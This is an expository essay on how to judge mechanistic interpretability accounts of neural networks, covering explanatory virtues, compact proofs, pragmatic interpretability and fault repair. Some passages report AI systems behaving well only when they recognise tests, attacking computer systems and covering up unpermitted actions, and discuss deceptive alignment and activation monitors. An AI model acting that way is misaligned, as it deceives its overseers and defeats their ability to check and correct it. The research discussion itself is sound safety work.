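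### Virtues that a matching account can have

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat simplicity as one of several *explanatory virtues*, properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They drew the virtues from four approaches in the philosophy of science, including Hempel's view that explanations appeal to laws, and physicist David Deutsch's view that good explanations are hard to vary. We can apply the main virtues to two accounts of the loop program, which adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. One account is a table of the program's outputs up to n = 1,000, and the other is the formula n(n + 1)/2.

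| Virtue | Table of outputs | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: it fits the data we already have | yes | yes |
| Precision: it rules out most other results | yes | yes |
| Consistency: it contains no contradiction | yes | yes |
| Falsifiability: some result would count against it | yes | yes |
| Simplicity | no | yes |
| Fruitfulness: it is right about new data | no | yes |
| Hard to vary: we can't easily adjust it to fit a contrary result | no | yes |
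| Causal-mechanistic: it gives the steps from input to output | no | no |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. The table of outputs has none of these, but the formula has all three, even though the loop never multiplies or halves anything. Only their causal-mechanistic requirement rules the formula out, and they impose it before comparing accounts on the other virtues. Without it, we would probably prefer the formula to a correct but longer description of the loop.

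An account can also fail by including too much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't count a record of every calculation a network performs on an input as a good explanation. Such a record is accurate and causal-mechanistic, but it is as complicated as the network itself and gives no new predictions.

Their mathematical definitions don't always capture these differences. One virtue, *co-explanation*, is supposed to reward an account for connecting separate observations. They define it as

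log (probability of all the data together / product of the probabilities of each piece of data)

Suppose we think a coin has either two heads or two tails, and that each is equally likely. The probability of heads on any one toss is 1/2, and the probability of ten heads in a row is also 1/2. Multiplying the ten separate probabilities gives only 1/1,024. The probability of the whole run is 512 times that product, so the account scores 9 bits (the logarithm of 512 to base 2) for connecting the tosses. But the formula for the loop and the table both give every output a probability of 1, so both score zero, even though only the formula connects the outputs.

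Simplicity also has several definitions, and they can rank accounts differently. We might count the entities in an account, measure its length in bits, or measure the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The first million digits of pi make a long list, but a short program can produce it. The choice of definition matters for sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into features. Researchers usually prefer explanations with few active features, which is a way of counting entities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length instead prevented unwanted splitting of features and gave researchers a principled way to decide how many to look for.

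### Shorter proofs as a sign of understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how well we understand a network by how much our account of it shortens a proof about its accuracy. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This proves a network's exact accuracy, but it takes a lot of computation and requires no understanding of how the network works.

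The researchers found that these networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. They used this account to write 102 proof strategies. Each strategy is a program that takes a network's weights and calculates an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. For any part of the network that the account doesn't explain, the program has to use the values that would lower accuracy the most.

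One strategy relies on the fact that the network combines its input numbers by taking a weighted average, so if it gives the right answer for certain simpler lists, it must also give the right answer for the list 10, 50, 30, 20. The simpler lists have the same largest number, the same last number, and at most one other number from the original list. The program therefore has to check far fewer cases. Other strategies use more of the account and check even fewer.

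| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler lists | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use the whole account | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the account is only approximately true. Some of them assume that the attention a number receives depends only on its size. Even among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks where this assumption was closer to the truth. The researchers also understood that some parts of the network's calculation hardly vary, and using this fact raised one guarantee from 35% to 70% with about the same amount of computation.

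This method has an advantage over preferring short accounts. A false account can't produce a false guarantee, because the program checks the account against the weights and assumes the worst case for every mismatch. If someone claimed that these networks return the first number in the list, the claim wouldn't help prove that they return the largest. But the guarantee is still about outputs, so the method would give us no reason to choose between two accounts that led to equally short and equally strong proofs.

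Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used the method to judge a disagreement between two earlier teams. Both had studied networks that learn to combine rearrangements, such as swapping the first two of five objects and then reversing the order of all five. One team concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and in effect multiply the matrices. The other concluded that they sort the rearrangements into families called cosets. Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had overlooked. The networks had learned small sets of points, such as the corners of a tetrahedron, and each rearrangement makes the points in a set change places.

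Using their account, they could guarantee a network's accuracy three times as fast as by trying every input, and the guaranteed accuracy was at least 95% for 45% of the networks. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from either of the earlier accounts. This is good evidence that the new account is more complete, though someone more ingenious might still find a useful proof based on an earlier one. The weaker guarantees for the other 55% could mean that the account is wrong about those networks or that the proof underestimates their accuracy.

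Compact proofs are hard to use on larger networks mainly because they have to cover the worst case. When several parts of a network each differ slightly from the account, the differences may mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up unless someone can show that they don't. Gross and colleagues found that this could make the allowance for error many times larger than the real error, even in a network with one layer. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

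### Objections to choosing the simplest account

Williams's objection that simplicity depends on the interpreter's vocabulary applies to description length too. If a language has a single character for the whole table of 100 sums, the table takes only 8 bits, while the rule takes 64. The usual reply is to count the bits needed to define that character for someone who doesn't know it, which brings the table back to about 1,300 bits. More generally, a program of fixed length can translate between any two general-purpose programming languages, so the choice of language changes description lengths by a limited amount.

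This reply works well when there is a lot of data, because the translation is then short by comparison. It works less well when two accounts differ by only a few dozen bits, as rival accounts of one circuit easily might. We also have to decide what the reader already knows. A mathematician who knows about cosets needs a shorter description of a network that uses them, even though the network is the same for every reader.

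A more serious objection is that the simplest account may be false. Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. The method taught in school would be a simpler account, but the model doesn't use it. Training rewards a network for correct outputs, which doesn't guarantee that the network will compute them in a simple way.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can handle new inputs only if it has picked up regularities in its training data, and that an account can be short by exploiting these regularities. However, they accept that models may also memorize answers or rely on a collection of rough rules. They call it a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. Even if the conjecture is true, the shortest account of a network's outputs may not describe the algorithm the network uses.

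Simplicity is therefore safer to use for choosing among accounts that have already passed tests of the network's internal states. It can rule out an account with "and 2 + 2 = 4" added to one of its steps, even though no experiment could. It can't always single out one account, since many equally small groups of neurons may each be enough to change an answer.

Researchers could also run more experiments before they resort to simplicity. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The price of knowing how a network computes* that we can calculate in advance what an experiment can establish and how many resources it will need. Both depend on how far the network's mechanism is, in terms of information, from the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. Suppose we claim that a network stores x + y. A short experiment should be enough if the nearest alternative gives clearly different results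 when we swap internal states, but if the results are almost the same, settling the matter may take more resources than we have.

### Judging an account by its uses

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team that studies the mechanisms of neural networks announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer them. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team would instead work on specific problems in making advanced AI safe and measure its progress by results. They call this *pragmatic interpretability*.

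One reason was their experience with sparse autoencoders, which they had studied for much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a network's activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't say what a somewhat smaller error meant or how small it had to be. They learned more when they tested the practical prediction that classifiers built from a few of these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found it mostly wrong.

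They now recommend that every project have a *proxy task*, an objective task where success would be real evidence of progress towards the larger goal. They also advise researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model questions or reading its written reasoning, and to develop complicated ones only if these fail. On this view, internal evidence has no special status and has to accomplish something that evidence that is easier to get can't.

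Their main example is Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stressed that this simple change had worked better than more complex methods. The researchers could weaken the effect of recognizing a test without knowing how the model recognized one. The 8% may not be the rate in ordinary use, because the subtraction removed only part of the effect and may have changed other things too.

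Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities over the following year. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons mostly concern the limits of behavioural evidence. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs and the written reasoning may miss more of what goes wrong. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Researchers investigating such incidents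 need to know what led the model to act as it did, which its outputs may not show.

Anthropic's plan therefore relies more on internal evidence than Google DeepMind's does. It includes monitors that read a model's activations, and the team has already used natural language autoencoders to audit a model before release. Such tools have to be right about the particular fact an investigator asks about, but they don't have to describe the model's whole mechanism. Lindsey doesn't think they are reliable enough yet to be the main line of defence.

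Some researchers think that judging work by its usefulness will discourage attempts at deeper understanding. One reader of Google DeepMind's announcement argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only work that would be useful within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, adds that studying a network's internal states takes a lot of resources, and researchers will have to compare the results with those of less demanding methods that ignore the internal states. On this view, the projects that survive will be those that improve a score, whether or not they help anyone understand the network.

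Nanda and colleagues accept curiosity-driven research if researchers set a time limit and eventually test the results on a practical task. They think complete reverse-engineering still seems far off, though they don't claim it is impossible. Cammarata is more optimistic. He reports that ordinary improvements to an image model's design made at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, when almost none had been before.

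A false account can be useful, just as it can be simple. For example, sailors can navigate by assuming that the stars turn around the Earth. To say whether an account of a network is good enough, we have to specify what we want to use the account for.

### Forecasting, unfamiliar inputs and repair

An account that matches a network's behaviour is enough if we only want to forecast the network's outputs on familiar inputs. Suppose an account agrees with the network on 3,000 inputs chosen at random from those the network will receive in use. If the account were wrong on 0.1% or more of such inputs, we would have had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. We can be fairly confident that the error rate is lower than that, without knowing anything about how the network works. But with an error rate just under 0.1%, the account could still be wrong almost a thousand times in a million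 uses, and we can't tell from the match whether those mistakes will be harmless.

We can infer very little about unfamiliar inputs from the same 3,000 matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that accounts that fit the available data equally well can disagree without limit about new data. For instance, the formula still matches the loop at n = 1,001 but not the stored table, and we have to look at the program to know whether it uses the loop or the table.

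The problem is worse when a system's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour, such as training a model on human feedback or searching for prompts that make it misbehave, can't reliably catch *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training while having other aims. An account based on such a model's behaviour in tests would be wrong about its behaviour outside them, which is what matters. Internal evidence can help, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, but it doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because an unfamiliar input may activate parts of the network that researchers haven't studied.

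An account that only matches a system's behaviour is usually not enough for repairing a fault, even if it predicts the fault perfectly. Suppose the loop program skips the number 50. It then returns n(n + 1)/2 when n is below 50, and 50 less than that when n is 50 or more. This formula describes the behaviour exactly, but we can't tell from it what to change, because a program that added every number correctly and then subtracted 50 whenever n was 50 or more would behave in the same way.

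We could leave the loop alone and add 50 to every answer from n = 50 upwards. To write this patch, we only need an account that matches the program's input-output behaviour, and every answer will be right. But if a colleague later corrects the loop to include the skipped number, the patched answers will be 50 too high. Training a network to stop giving certain wrong answers carries a similar risk, because the cause may remain and show up in other ways.

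A repair doesn't require a complete account of the mechanism either. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers traced a model's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions to a single internal feature. Adjusting that feature raised the model's accuracy from 48.1% to 93%, though the team describes the results in these updates as preliminary. The researchers had to know which feature to adjust and in which direction, and they couldn't have learned this from a record of the model's answers. To find out whether the adjustment had damaged anything else, they would have to test the model's outputs again.
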